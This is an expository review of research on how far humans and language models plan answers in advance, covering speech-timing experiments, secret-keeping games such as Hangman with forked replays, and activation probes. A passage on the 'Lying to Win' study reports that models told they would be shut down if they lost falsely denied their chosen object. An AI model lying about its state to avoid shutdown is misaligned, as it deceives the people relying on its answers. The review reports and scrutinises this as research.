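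In Levelt's model the stages overlap, because each starts as soon as it gets a small piece of input from the one before. Ferreira and Swets illustrate this in *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (2002) with a speaker who wants to say that 10 plus 7 is 17. If the idea of ten comes to mind first, the speaker can say "ten" before knowing how the sentence will end. Starting with "ten" then makes a sentence like "Ten and seven make seventeen" more likely than "Seventeen is the sum of ten and seven".

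Experiments differ on how often people talk this way. Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri gave Dutch speakers a phrase such as "the water" and asked "What do you seek?" When the speakers had to reply in a full sentence as fast as they could, the delay before they spoke depended only on how complex the opening of the sentence was. When they had time to prepare, it depended on the whole sentence. Antje Meyer played a distracting word to people who were about to say a sentence with two nouns. A word related in meaning to either noun delayed them, but a word related in sound did so only if it resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently selected both nouns but retrieved the sound of only the first. According to *Scope of Message Planning* (2025), researchers also disagree about whether speakers finish planning the message before they start planning the sentence.

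### Sums with and without a deadline

Arithmetic is a good test because the experimenter knows the answer and can control how hard it is to find. In 1998 Marc Brysbaert and colleagues had people say the answers to additions such as 21 + 4. French speakers, who say the tens first, were 56 ms faster with 21 + 4 than with 4 + 21. Dutch speakers, who say the units first ("five and twenty"), were 51 ms faster with 4 + 21. The difference between the languages disappeared when people typed their answers. It looked as if speakers worked out the first word of the answer and calculated the rest while speaking.

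Ferreira and Swets had 96 students add pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 22. One group said only the sum, another said "43 is the answer", and another said "The answer is 43". Students who started talking before they calculated should have started much sooner in the last group, since "The answer is" is the same every time. Yet all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to begin, and harder sums delayed them all equally. A hard ones digit, which comes last in the sentence, added 274 ms to the wait. Saying "The answer is" then took a little under half a second. That time varied by no more than 30 ms with the difficulty of the digits, and it was longer when the tens were easy. The students had evidently worked out the whole sum before they started speaking.

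But they had no reason to hurry. In a second experiment, 50 students had to say "The answer is" and the sum while a bar shrank on the screen. If they had not begun when it ran out, after two to four seconds, the computer beeped. The problem also stayed on the screen while they talked, which it had not done before. On the same kind of sum, the results were:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
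| Time before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Extra delay before speaking if the ones digit was hard | 274 ms (all three groups) | 26 ms |
| Extra time on "The answer is" if the ones digit was hard | 13 ms (not significant) | 42 ms |
| Correct answers | 94% | 96% |

With the deadline, students did much of the arithmetic while saying "The answer is". They also stretched out the digits. Hesitations such as "um" were rare, at 21 in nearly 2,700 sentences, but 19 of them came straight after "is", when the speaker had to give the answer and didn't have it yet. Of those 19, 17 were in sums with a hard ones digit.

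Ferreira and Swets emphasise that a hard final digit still delayed the first word, even under pressure, and conclude that people always do some planning but control how much. The delay was only 26 ms, though, and someone might need that long just to notice that a sum looks awkward, without having any part of the result. On easier problems with a one-digit number, students began slightly *sooner* when the tens were hard, which doesn't quite fit the conclusion either. The large difference between the two experiments is a more reliable finding. A person who says "The answer is 43" may have the answer at the first word or may still be looking for it, and a listener would have trouble telling which.

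### Preparing an answer during the question

In conversation, the gap between speakers averages about 200 ms, roughly the length of a syllable. Preparing even a single common word takes at least 600 ms. People must therefore start planning their replies while the other person is still talking.

To find out when people start planning an answer, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, ran a quiz in Dutch and recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 participants. Each question had two versions. "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" can be answered from the middle onward, while "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?" can be answered only at the end. Participants answered 640 ms after the end of the early version and 950 ms after the end of the late one.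 About half a second after "007", in either position, the recordings showed a large positive change in voltage. In the early version this was on average 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The change probably came in part from brain areas that other studies connect with choosing words and preparing their sounds.

A second group of 30 people heard the same questions but only had to memorise them. Their change in voltage was smaller and seemed to come from brain areas associated with attention. More than 90% of this group said they had tried to think of the answer anyway, so the larger signal in the quiz group probably reflects preparation to speak as well as finding the answer. The recordings show when some process began, but not whether a participant was thinking of James Bond or of a wrong answer.

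Barthel, Sauppe and colleagues (2016), in *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used eye movements to study what speakers were planning to say. German speakers heard a partner list some objects and then named any others on their own screen. Some of the partner's sentences ended with the last object and others with a verb, which took about 600 ms and added nothing the listener needed. In both cases, about 400 ms after the partner's last noun began, listeners started to look towards the object they would name first. They replied about 100 ms sooner after sentences with a final verb (749 and 761 ms, against 842 and 867 ms), so they had been preparing their reply during the verb.

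But they had not gained nearly the full 600 ms, and in the quiz a head start of over two seconds saved only 310 ms. This is partly because people wait for their turn. *Next Speakers Plan Their Turn Early and Speak after Turn-Final "Go-Signals"* (Barthel, Meyer and Levinson, 2017) describes speakers who plan early and then wait until they detect that the other person is finishing. A 2023 ultrasound study of the tongue, *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*, similarly found that people delay preparing their speech organs. Listening may also interfere with planning. When Matthias Sjerps and Antje Meyer had people tap their fingers in a fixed pattern while they listened and then spoke, the tapping got worse only near the end of the other speaker's turn, although they could have started planning far earlier. However, participants in that study heard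 a recording instead of a live partner, and what they had to say was not a reply to it. A 2023 review, *Timing in Conversation*, concludes that planning while listening is possible and does make replies faster.

### Neurons that predict the next sounds

A few studies have recorded from individual neurons, or small groups of them, just before people speak. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients, who produced over 4,000 words while awake for brain surgery. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the sounds of each word from the neurons' activity in the half-second before it, the same method as a probe on a language model. Given two words, only one of which contained a certain kind of sound, the classifier could tell them apart about 75% of the time,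 compared with 48% for chance. Prefixes and suffixes were easiest to predict about 400 ms before the word, individual sounds about 200 ms before, and syllables about 70 ms before. That order agrees with models like Levelt's, in which the speaker retrieves the parts of a word before its sounds and then groups the sounds into syllables.

These neurons did not simply respond to speech. The researchers also recorded neural activity while three of the patients listened to words, and mostly different neurons carried information about the sounds. But half a second is only a short time before speaking, and Khanna and colleagues did not test how the patients chose a meaning or arranged a sentence.

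Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, studied how much of an utterance a speaker prepares at once. Two people with paralysis, who already had electrodes implanted in areas that control speech, heard nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", waited for a signal and then tried to say them. During the wait, a classifier could identify the first, second and third consonants from the neural activity. The pattern for a word was approximately the sum of separate patterns, one for each sound in its position. When the utterance had more than one word, the activity was largely limited to the first word.

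The sounds of a whole word can be ready before a person begins to say it, but the sounds of later words mostly are not, at least in these areas. The speaker may still have some idea what the later words will be, since Meyer's results with distractors suggested that speakers choose a later noun before they retrieve its sound. The participants in this experiment also did not have to find an answer, because they had just heard the word they were to say.

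### Knowing an answer without its word

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a speaker can't produce a word but feels sure of knowing it and close to remembering it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) estimates that this happens to people about once a week, often with names, and that they recall the word during the experience about half the time.

*Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) describes the first experiment on these states, which Roger Brown and David McNeill published in 1966. Brown and McNeill read 56 students definitions of rare words, such as "a flat-bottomed wooden boat" for "sampan", and collected 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of these, the student later recalled the word without help or recognised it as the one they had been looking for. In 57% of those cases, the student had correctly given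 its first letter. Students also produced more words that sounded like the target, such as "sandbag", than words with a similar meaning. Brown and McNeill concluded that people in this state retrieve part of the word.

They had not asked for first letters when students failed to recall a word *without* the feeling, so they had no baseline. Later work has made the conclusion look doubtful. Andrew Huebert and colleagues found in 2023 that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state offer more guesses, but that each guess is hardly more likely to be right. Scientific American reports that, on average across several experiments, first-letter guesses were right about 11% of the time in the tip-of-the-tongue state and 8% otherwise. Participants believed they were right 58% of the time in that state and 7% otherwise.

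Grammar provides better evidence. Every Italian noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects the choice is arbitrary. Masculine *sasso* and feminine *pietra* both mean "stone", so someone who has only the idea of a stone can't work out the gender of the word they want. Vigliocco and colleagues gave 60 Italian students definitions of 54 nouns, and whenever a student couldn't produce the noun, they asked for its gender. Students who later recognised the noun as the one they were after had given the right gender 84% of the time. Those who didn't recognise it were right 53% of the time, which is about chance. Even students who could report nothing about the sound of the noun were right 80% of the time. The last letter of many Italian nouns indicates their gender, but the result was the same for nouns whose endings give no clue.

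Huebert's objection is weak here because the students had to guess the gender every time, so they could not raise their score by guessing more often. They had selected a particular word and its grammar, which Levelt calls the lemma, but did not have its sound. This is about as direct as evidence from behaviour alone can be that a person's answer is in place before its pronunciation.

The feeling of knowing is a weaker kind of access. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people who had failed to recall an answer whether they would recognise it, and their predictions were better than chance on a later recognition test. People can therefore judge whether an answer is in memory without producing it, but the judgement may rest on something other than the answer. For example, someone may expect to recognise the name of Rwanda's southern neighbour because they have read a lot about Rwanda. Cleary and Schwartz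 report that most researchers now attribute the tip-of-the-tongue feeling to processes that tend to accompany retrieval, and no longer to partial retrieval of the word itself.

### What people can report about their own answers

The students' confidence in their first letters raises the wider question of whether self-reports are reliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

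In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The intended answer was the brand Tide. Across several such questions, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the intended answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

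Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this sets an unfair standard. The influence of the word pairs shows up only when groups are compared, and no student could see the other group. A student who would have said "Tide" anyway was also right not to mention the ocean. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are attending to at the moment, but go wrong when asked afterwards for causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are thinking about or intend to do. Their evidence is therefore a reason to doubt a person's account of why they thought of Paris, but not their report that they had thought of a city.

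Experiments on *choice blindness* also cast doubt on people's reports of what they had in mind. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% when counting those who said later that something had seemed wrong. In the remaining cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings.

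In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the switches, so people can apparently remember more about a choice than they normally recall. It is also easy to lose track of which of two similar faces one chose, whereas few people who had just said "Paris" would accept "Lyon" as their answer. Still, the experiment shows that people can base a fluent and sincere explanation on what is in front of them rather than on any memory of the choice. In the same way, people who have finished a sentence could get the impression that they had known the answer from the first word.

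### Differences that remain

People often start a sentence without a complete plan, and their accounts of how they finished it are unreliable. But they can do some things that a language model's generation loop doesn't allow.

A person can think of a number between 1 and 10, say "done", talk about something else for several minutes and then report the number. The conversation doesn't determine the number, because the same person might have picked a different one after exactly the same words, and would then have been in a different state from then on. A language model can keep such a choice only by writing it down.

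Signals in the brain also run in loops, so the result of a late stage of processing can return to an earlier one while the person is silent. The activity that Krasa and colleagues recorded persisted through a silent delay. A person can use such a delay to keep thinking. When Ferreira and Swets gave students sums that required carrying, the students waited longer before they spoke, between 3.1 and 3.9 seconds. In a language model, by contrast, nothing in the cache changes between one token and the next.

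A person can also withhold an answer they have in mind. The participants in the quiz seem to have begun preparing "James Bond" more than two seconds before they could politely say it, and in that time they could have decided to say nothing. A model can write a refusal or a false answer while its activations may still encode the true one. But it cannot keep computing without writing, because every further step adds a token.

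## Games that require the model to keep a secret

A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually chosen one, but a language model might write the same sentence without having done so. To test whether models have chosen an object, researchers have had them host guessing games and then replayed the games from the same point.

### Regenerating the reveal

In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes/no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a game in which a chat model is the first player. When the human gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the human then regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names an entirely different object that fits just as well. As in Shkolnikov's game with a secret number,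 both replies start from the same internal state, so the model had not settled on an object beforehand.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as holding a *superposition* of objects, meaning a probability distribution over everything that fits the conversation so far. Each answer rules some objects out. They think the same is true of the character a chat model plays. The opening instructions describe an assistant only briefly, so many characters fit, and each reply narrows the range. In their account, the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. The account is about whether the model has committed to one object or character, and they explicitly take no position on whether it represents any of them internally.

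*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) gives an example from a ten-question guessing game for physics classes, played with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025. After the model said its object was man-made, it was asked whether the object was relatively small. It answered yes, and the game ended with a lamp. When the same question was asked 16 times from the same point, the model answered yes 14 times and no twice. Continuing from one of the noes led to a car. The differing answers are weaker evidence that the model had not settled on an object than differing objects at the reveal would be, because "relatively small" is vague, and a player thinking of a suitcase might also answer either way.

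### Forked games of Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the idea quantitatively in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Each model hosted while a simple program played four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation into six branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the other five, they asked "Is the secret word …?" about a different candidate. The candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the blanks and the letters guessed so far. A run passed if the model confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms.

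The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS (OpenAI, 2025) and Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025), all of which write private reasoning before they reply. In the ordinary condition, the researchers deleted this reasoning after each turn, as many chat systems do. In another, they kept it. The table gives the share of 50 runs that passed.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning deleted | Patient, reasoning kept |
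|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The turn at which the conversation forked made little difference. GPT-OSS 120B without its reasoning passed between 8% and 18% of Hangman runs whether the fork came after two, four, six or eight turns.

Models failed in several ways. Qwen3 32B often named its illness while the player was still asking about symptoms. That counts as a failure even if the model remembers the illness, which probably explains why keeping its reasoning helped so little. Other models kept the game going but confirmed two or more words, or denied the word they had revealed and confirmed another. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate. A single player wouldn't notice this last failure because each denial occurs in a separate branch, and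 "no" is a good guess about any one word when many would fit.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency with numbers. They used conversations in which the model had just said that it had thought of an integer between 1 and 10, and asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 fresh trials for each. A host who has picked a number x and answers honestly says yes to i exactly when x = i, so the ten frequencies of "yes" should add up to 1:

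Σ_i P(yes | i) = Σ_i P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models they tested, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered that they had a number, then answered no to nearly every number it could have been. A sum of 1 would not have proved that a model had a number, because a host with no number who says yes one time in ten also reaches it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 on this range, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

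### What the impossibility theorem covers

Baldelli and colleagues argue that a larger model would not solve the problem. They define a *Private State Interactive Task* as a task in which an agent privately chooses a secret s at the start and then answers each input x_t by a fixed rule R(s, H_{t−1}, x_t), where H_{t−1} is the visible conversation so far. In Hangman, the rule is to show where a guessed letter occurs in the word. A *public-only* agent draws its reply from a distribution that depends only on H_{t−1} and x_t. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both that its replies always fit one fixed secret and that the visible conversation leaves the secret undetermined until the rules of the game settle it.

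The proof uses a point in the game when two secrets are still possible. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ d", so that the word could be "hand" or "card", and the player guesses R. The host must say yes if the word is "card" and no if it is "hand". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same probability of saying yes in both, even if it samples its answers randomly. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases.

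This argument works only if the same conversation could have occurred with either secret. An agent could follow a fixed rule of choosing "planet" whenever an opening message proposes Hangman. It would store nothing and derive "planet" again at every turn, yet it would answer each letter correctly and pass the fork test. For most of the game, a player who sees only the blanks couldn't rule out other words, so the agent would meet both conditions that are incompatible under the theorem. Its rule could even depend on the exact wording of the opening message, so that different players get different words. But it couldn't choose "planet" in one game and "python" in another after identical openings. The theorem holds for secrets that the visible text and the agent's fixed rules leave undetermined, and the cache can't hold such secrets either because it is deterministic.

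Real models resemble the "planet" agent more than one might expect. When Baldelli and colleagues collected the words that models revealed, GPT-OSS 120B heavily favoured "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". When playing patients, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B both tended to have sarcoidosis. With numbers, such a habit can almost substitute for remembering a choice. At a temperature of 0.1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, to 8 in 0.5% and to no other number, so its rates of saying yes summed to 0.985. From these answers alone, GPT-4o would appear to have picked a number, usually 7.

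Despite this habit, GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of Hangman runs. The theorem alone can't explain that result, since these models could have passed by working out their top choice of word again at every turn, which they mostly didn't do.

### How long a host without a secret can last

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which a program can check every answer exactly. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digit and no leading zero, which leaves 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. The host scores each guess with a plus for every digit in the right place and a minus for every digit that is in the number but in the wrong place. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2. After each score, the program lists the numbers that fit all the scores so far, and if there are none, the host's scores contradict each other.

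Researchers simulated hosts that had not chosen a number, against a player who always guessed a number consistent with the host's earlier answers. One host ignored the history and gave each guess a score that was plausible on its own. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games by the second turn, 52% by the fourth, 79% by the fifth and all of them by the seventh. Contradictions are less likely early on because many numbers still fit the answers. With an honest host, the median count of remaining numbers was 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two and 5 after four. A host that respected the history on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that did so on 80% of turns contradicted itself in 41%.

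A host is harder to catch if it keeps every score consistent with the earlier ones. Before each score, it draws a number at random from those that fit all the earlier scores, scores the guess against it, and then forgets it. If N numbers still fit and n of them would give a certain score, this host gives that score with probability n/N. So does an honest host who drew a number at random before the game, because each of the N numbers is equally likely to be the secret, given the scores so far. For example, only ten of the 27,216 possible numbers give +3 −2 for an opening guess of 12345, so either host gives that score with probability 10/27,216. Since the probabilities match at every turn, the two hosts produce any given game equally often. In 300 simulated games with each host, the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both.

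Even perfectly consistent answers therefore do not show that a host has chosen anything. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model from 2025, avoided contradiction in 95.5% of games, and the cheapest model in the same family did so in 82.5%. The list and the attributes of each word were in the context throughout, so a model could have checked each answer against the list without ever choosing a word. Badola and colleagues did not replay any games from the same point, which would have distinguished such a model from one that had chosen a word.

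### Five games against ChatGPT Voice

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode. A web page chose each guess at random from the numbers that still fitted ChatGPT's earlier scores, and read it aloud. ChatGPT claimed at the start of every game to have picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In the fourth game, only 73685 fitted its first six scores, but when the page guessed that number, ChatGPT scored it +2 instead of saying it was correct. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT named one in four of the games, and each number contradicted at least four of the scores it had given. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

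Five games on one account, on one day and in one language can't establish how often ChatGPT contradicts itself. A system that contradicts itself in only 55% of games would do so in all five about one time in twenty. Kocakir and Ugurdag compared the games with their simulated hosts and estimated that ChatGPT respected the history on about 30% of turns, though the data were reasonably compatible with anything up to 60%. They call this an order-of-magnitude statement.

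The contradictions also have more than one possible cause. A host that has a number but compares digits badly will contradict itself too, and the games included no replays that could rule this out. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, bad comparisons seem to have mattered more than a missing secret. GPT-4o (again the August 2024 version) claimed to have an object in mind and answered up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than other things. It got through 13.5% of games without a contradiction. When the researchers told it at every step what its object was, the share rose to only 21%, and adding the correct rankings of all the objects raised it to 27.5%. GPT-4o therefore still failed most games when it had nothing to keep in mind, which counts against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object in mind.

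### When the choice is written down

Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a model could easily overcome the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible conversation. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had models record their choice while playing 20 Questions with a list of three to five objects. At every turn, the model had to fill in three fields: the selected object, some reasoning, and a yes or no. The fields stayed in the context, so the model could read its earlier choice before each answer. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy.

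With no threat in the instructions, none of the three models ever denied all the objects. When the instructions said that the model would lose if it admitted its object, and would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. That description makes more sense here than it would for GPT-OSS 20B, which also denied every word in Hangman but had no record of a word to lie about. But this doesn't prove deception, because the measure counts only denials, and a model could write a different object in each copy and truthfully deny the one in the question.

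Private reasoning has the same effect as such a field if the system keeps it between turns, as the Hangman results show. A short private note is also enough. Baldelli and colleagues built a system that rewrote one after each turn, usually in under 100 tokens, and the four models using it passed 76% to 100% of Hangman runs. Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much context. Four existing memory systems, which store notes on the conversation and look them up later, didn't help in Hangman (0% to 14% of runs passed), presumably because the word had never appeared in the conversation.

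Deleting a model's reasoning between turns can make its play inconsistent. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Google's Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn, the model chose "GALAXY" and printed six blanks. The reasoning containing that choice was deleted before the next turn. When asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned from the word "JUNGLE" and answered that it didn't.

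Some newer systems keep this text. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a 2026 page for developers, says that earlier reasoning stays in the context by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models. OpenAI treats each request as independent, but developers can turn on a setting that shows a model its reasoning from all earlier turns, if the model supports it. Consumer apps may differ from these developer settings, and Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation on whether voice products keep any reasoning. Keeping the text also helps only if the model has written the secret in it. GPT-5.1, which Baldelli and colleagues tried on the same day as Gemini 3, displayed no reasoning for Hangman.

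Huang and colleagues tested models with a magic trick in which the user asks the model to think of four numbers and then to copy, move and remove them in a fixed order. Whatever the four numbers were, the last one left equals one that the user told the model to set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, named two equal numbers at the end in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons in writing, did so in all 150 trials. But R1 could have picked four numbers when the final question arrived and carried out the whole trick then, so its perfect score doesn't show that it had chosen any numbers before that point.

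Keeping its earlier reasoning gives a model a committed answer that stays the same across replays. But the model has already written "galaxy" where the player can't see it before it prints six blanks, so its success in the game is no evidence that its activations encoded the word before it wrote it.

### Answers that the question determines

Unlike "Think of an object", the question "What is the capital of France?" determines its answer, so a model can work it out again whenever it needs to. If someone forked a conversation after that question, a competent model would name Paris in one branch, confirm Paris in another and reject Lyon in a third. Students who played Tufino's game asked why a model whose object keeps changing solves textbook physics problems so reliably. Tufino's explanation is that the conditions of a physics problem concentrate the probability on a few continuations, whereas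 "I am thinking of an object" leaves it spread over many.

Failing at Hangman therefore isn't evidence that a model lacks a representation of "Paris" when it reaches the question mark. Passing the fork test on capitals wouldn't show that the model has one either, because it could work out the answer separately in each branch.

Even in Hangman, a model that hasn't chosen a word may still encode a leaning towards one. GPT-OSS 120B may print six blanks because its activations already favour "planet", much as a leaning towards "elephant" raises the probability of "an". Or it may just tend to print six. A player can't tell which from the blanks alone.

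## Probes: predicting the answer from activations

If a language model is hosting a game of Hangman, a researcher running the model could use a probe to look for the secret word in its activations. Most researchers have used probes on ordinary questions and requests, to predict something about the reply before the model starts writing it.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a model has to continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal. To find out whether its activations encode the animal in advance, a researcher would:

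1. run the model on many story openings and save the residual stream vector at the last token of each prompt
2. let the model write its continuations and label each saved vector with the animal that appears
3. train a classifier on most of these examples to predict the label from the vector
4. test the classifier on the remaining openings.

The simplest classifier is linear. It gives animal k the score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the saved vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts w_k and b_k but not the language model. Some researchers add a small layer of artificial neurons so the probe can combine features in more complicated ways. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer of the model, because information may be easy to extract from a middle layer and hard to extract from the last one.

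If four animals are equally common, guessing is right 25% of the time. If a probe does better than that on new openings, the activations contain information about which animal the model will write. Each label must be the animal the model actually wrote, even if that answer was wrong.

The capital of France is a poor test case for probing because a probe could predict "Paris" just by detecting that the prompt mentions France. Stories and multiple-choice questions work better because very different prompts can lead to the same answer, such as the same animal in a story or the same letter in a multiple-choice question.

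### From the next few words to the whole reply

Early work looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model with six billion parameters. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activation vector at "in" has to favour "New", but it might also encode "York". In a middle layer, a linear map from such vectors to the token after next was right about a quarter of the time, compared with 20% for guessing each token from the one before it. A more elaborate method reached 48% by copying the vector into a second run of the model, after a short prefix trained to bring out what the vector encodes, and letting the remaining layers decode it.

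Some of that success comes from the real next token, "New", which the second run also receives and which makes "York" easier to predict. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method got the token after that right 95% of the time when GPT-J had been more than 90% confident of the next token, and 26% of the time when it had been less than 30% confident.

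In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of whole replies. They used four chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2), along with their base models.

| What the probe predicts | What the model has to do | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply in tokens | Answer an open-ended request | None (a number) |
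| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in steps | None (a number) |
| Animal | Continue a story | 25% |
| Option chosen | Explain briefly, then choose one of five | 20% |
| Whether the chosen option is right | Analyse a medical or science question, then choose | 50% |
| Whether the verdict is right | Discuss a statement, then agree or not | 50% |

The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values for the chat models, and less strongly for the base models. In the other four tasks, the probes did better than guessing for both kinds of model, though Dong and colleagues plot these scores without listing them. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, such as a different set of stories, but less well. The models came from four families and ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, probes predicted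 length and animals better in the larger models, but a larger model from one family was not always better than a smaller one from another.

These scores don't isolate what a model encodes at the end of the prompt, because Dong and colleagues, to get more data, also took activations from replies they had cut off a few tokens before the animal or the option. By then, a model might have written that someone looking for people "would go to a populated area", which makes it easy to predict that it will choose the option "populated areas". Their analysis by position is more informative. Accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and rose again before the animal appeared. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then attends to local detail and returns to the outline. The dip might also come from the probe's training data, if most of the cut-off replies ended close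 to the animal or the option.

The models wrote with greedy decoding, so these results don't show whether they had committed to an animal or an option. A good forecast of length doesn't imply that the model has a target length either. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) note that models often miss a requested length, and attribute this to the lack of an internal representation of length. They trained four small models to hit a requested length and to count the words in their own output, which raised scores on tests of length by about 21 points on average. A probe could still predict length when the model keeps no count, because it can detect the kind of request. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer reply than a request for a synonym.

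### How quickly the information fades

Length and correctness are properties of a whole reply. Researchers who try to predict a particular later token from activations usually find little information about tokens more than a few positions ahead.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers. Yan and colleagues then used linear regression to predict later numbers from the activations at earlier tokens. The share of the variation in the numbers that the regression accounted for (R²) fell sharply as the distance between the earlier token and the predicted number grew. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three numbers, R² rose as the sequence went on, to nearly 0.8 for Llama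 and nearly 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain both results by a mismatch between human text and the model's own. In their account, the model's predictions of the continuation are uncertain after a human-written prompt, so its early plans are unreliable and soon change, but they become stable as its own text accumulates. A simpler explanation is that models using greedy decoding often repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict however far ahead. The regression also had thousands of inputs but only 69 sequences to fit at each position, and Yan and colleagues report how well it fitted without describing a test on new sequences. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain the rise, since every position had the same number of sequences, but it makes values near 1 less impressive.

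The paper's second experiment didn't use activations. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued a series it had written itself, the average was 9.4. For Qwen, this change made no significant difference at any of the seven means tested, so only Llama's results support the idea that a model's own text steadies it.

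*Internal Planning in Language Models*, which used compressed activations, found that how fast the information fades also depends on the task. On the formal grammar, the activations held about a fifth as much information about the tenth later token as about the first. In the path-finding task, the prompt lists connections between numbered points and the model writes a route from point 1 to point 2. On routes with two intermediate stops, the prompt's activations held more information about the second stop than about the first. The model may be working backwards from the goal.

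Each of these prompts allowed two correct routes with no intermediate stops in common, and also contained a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its earlier activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes the ratio fell to 1.45, and the model found a correct route only 60% of the time. So a model can encode an answer that it never writes. These results come from small models trained only for this task. They are averages over many prompts, so they can't show how a model arrived at any single route.

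### Predicting whether the answer will be right

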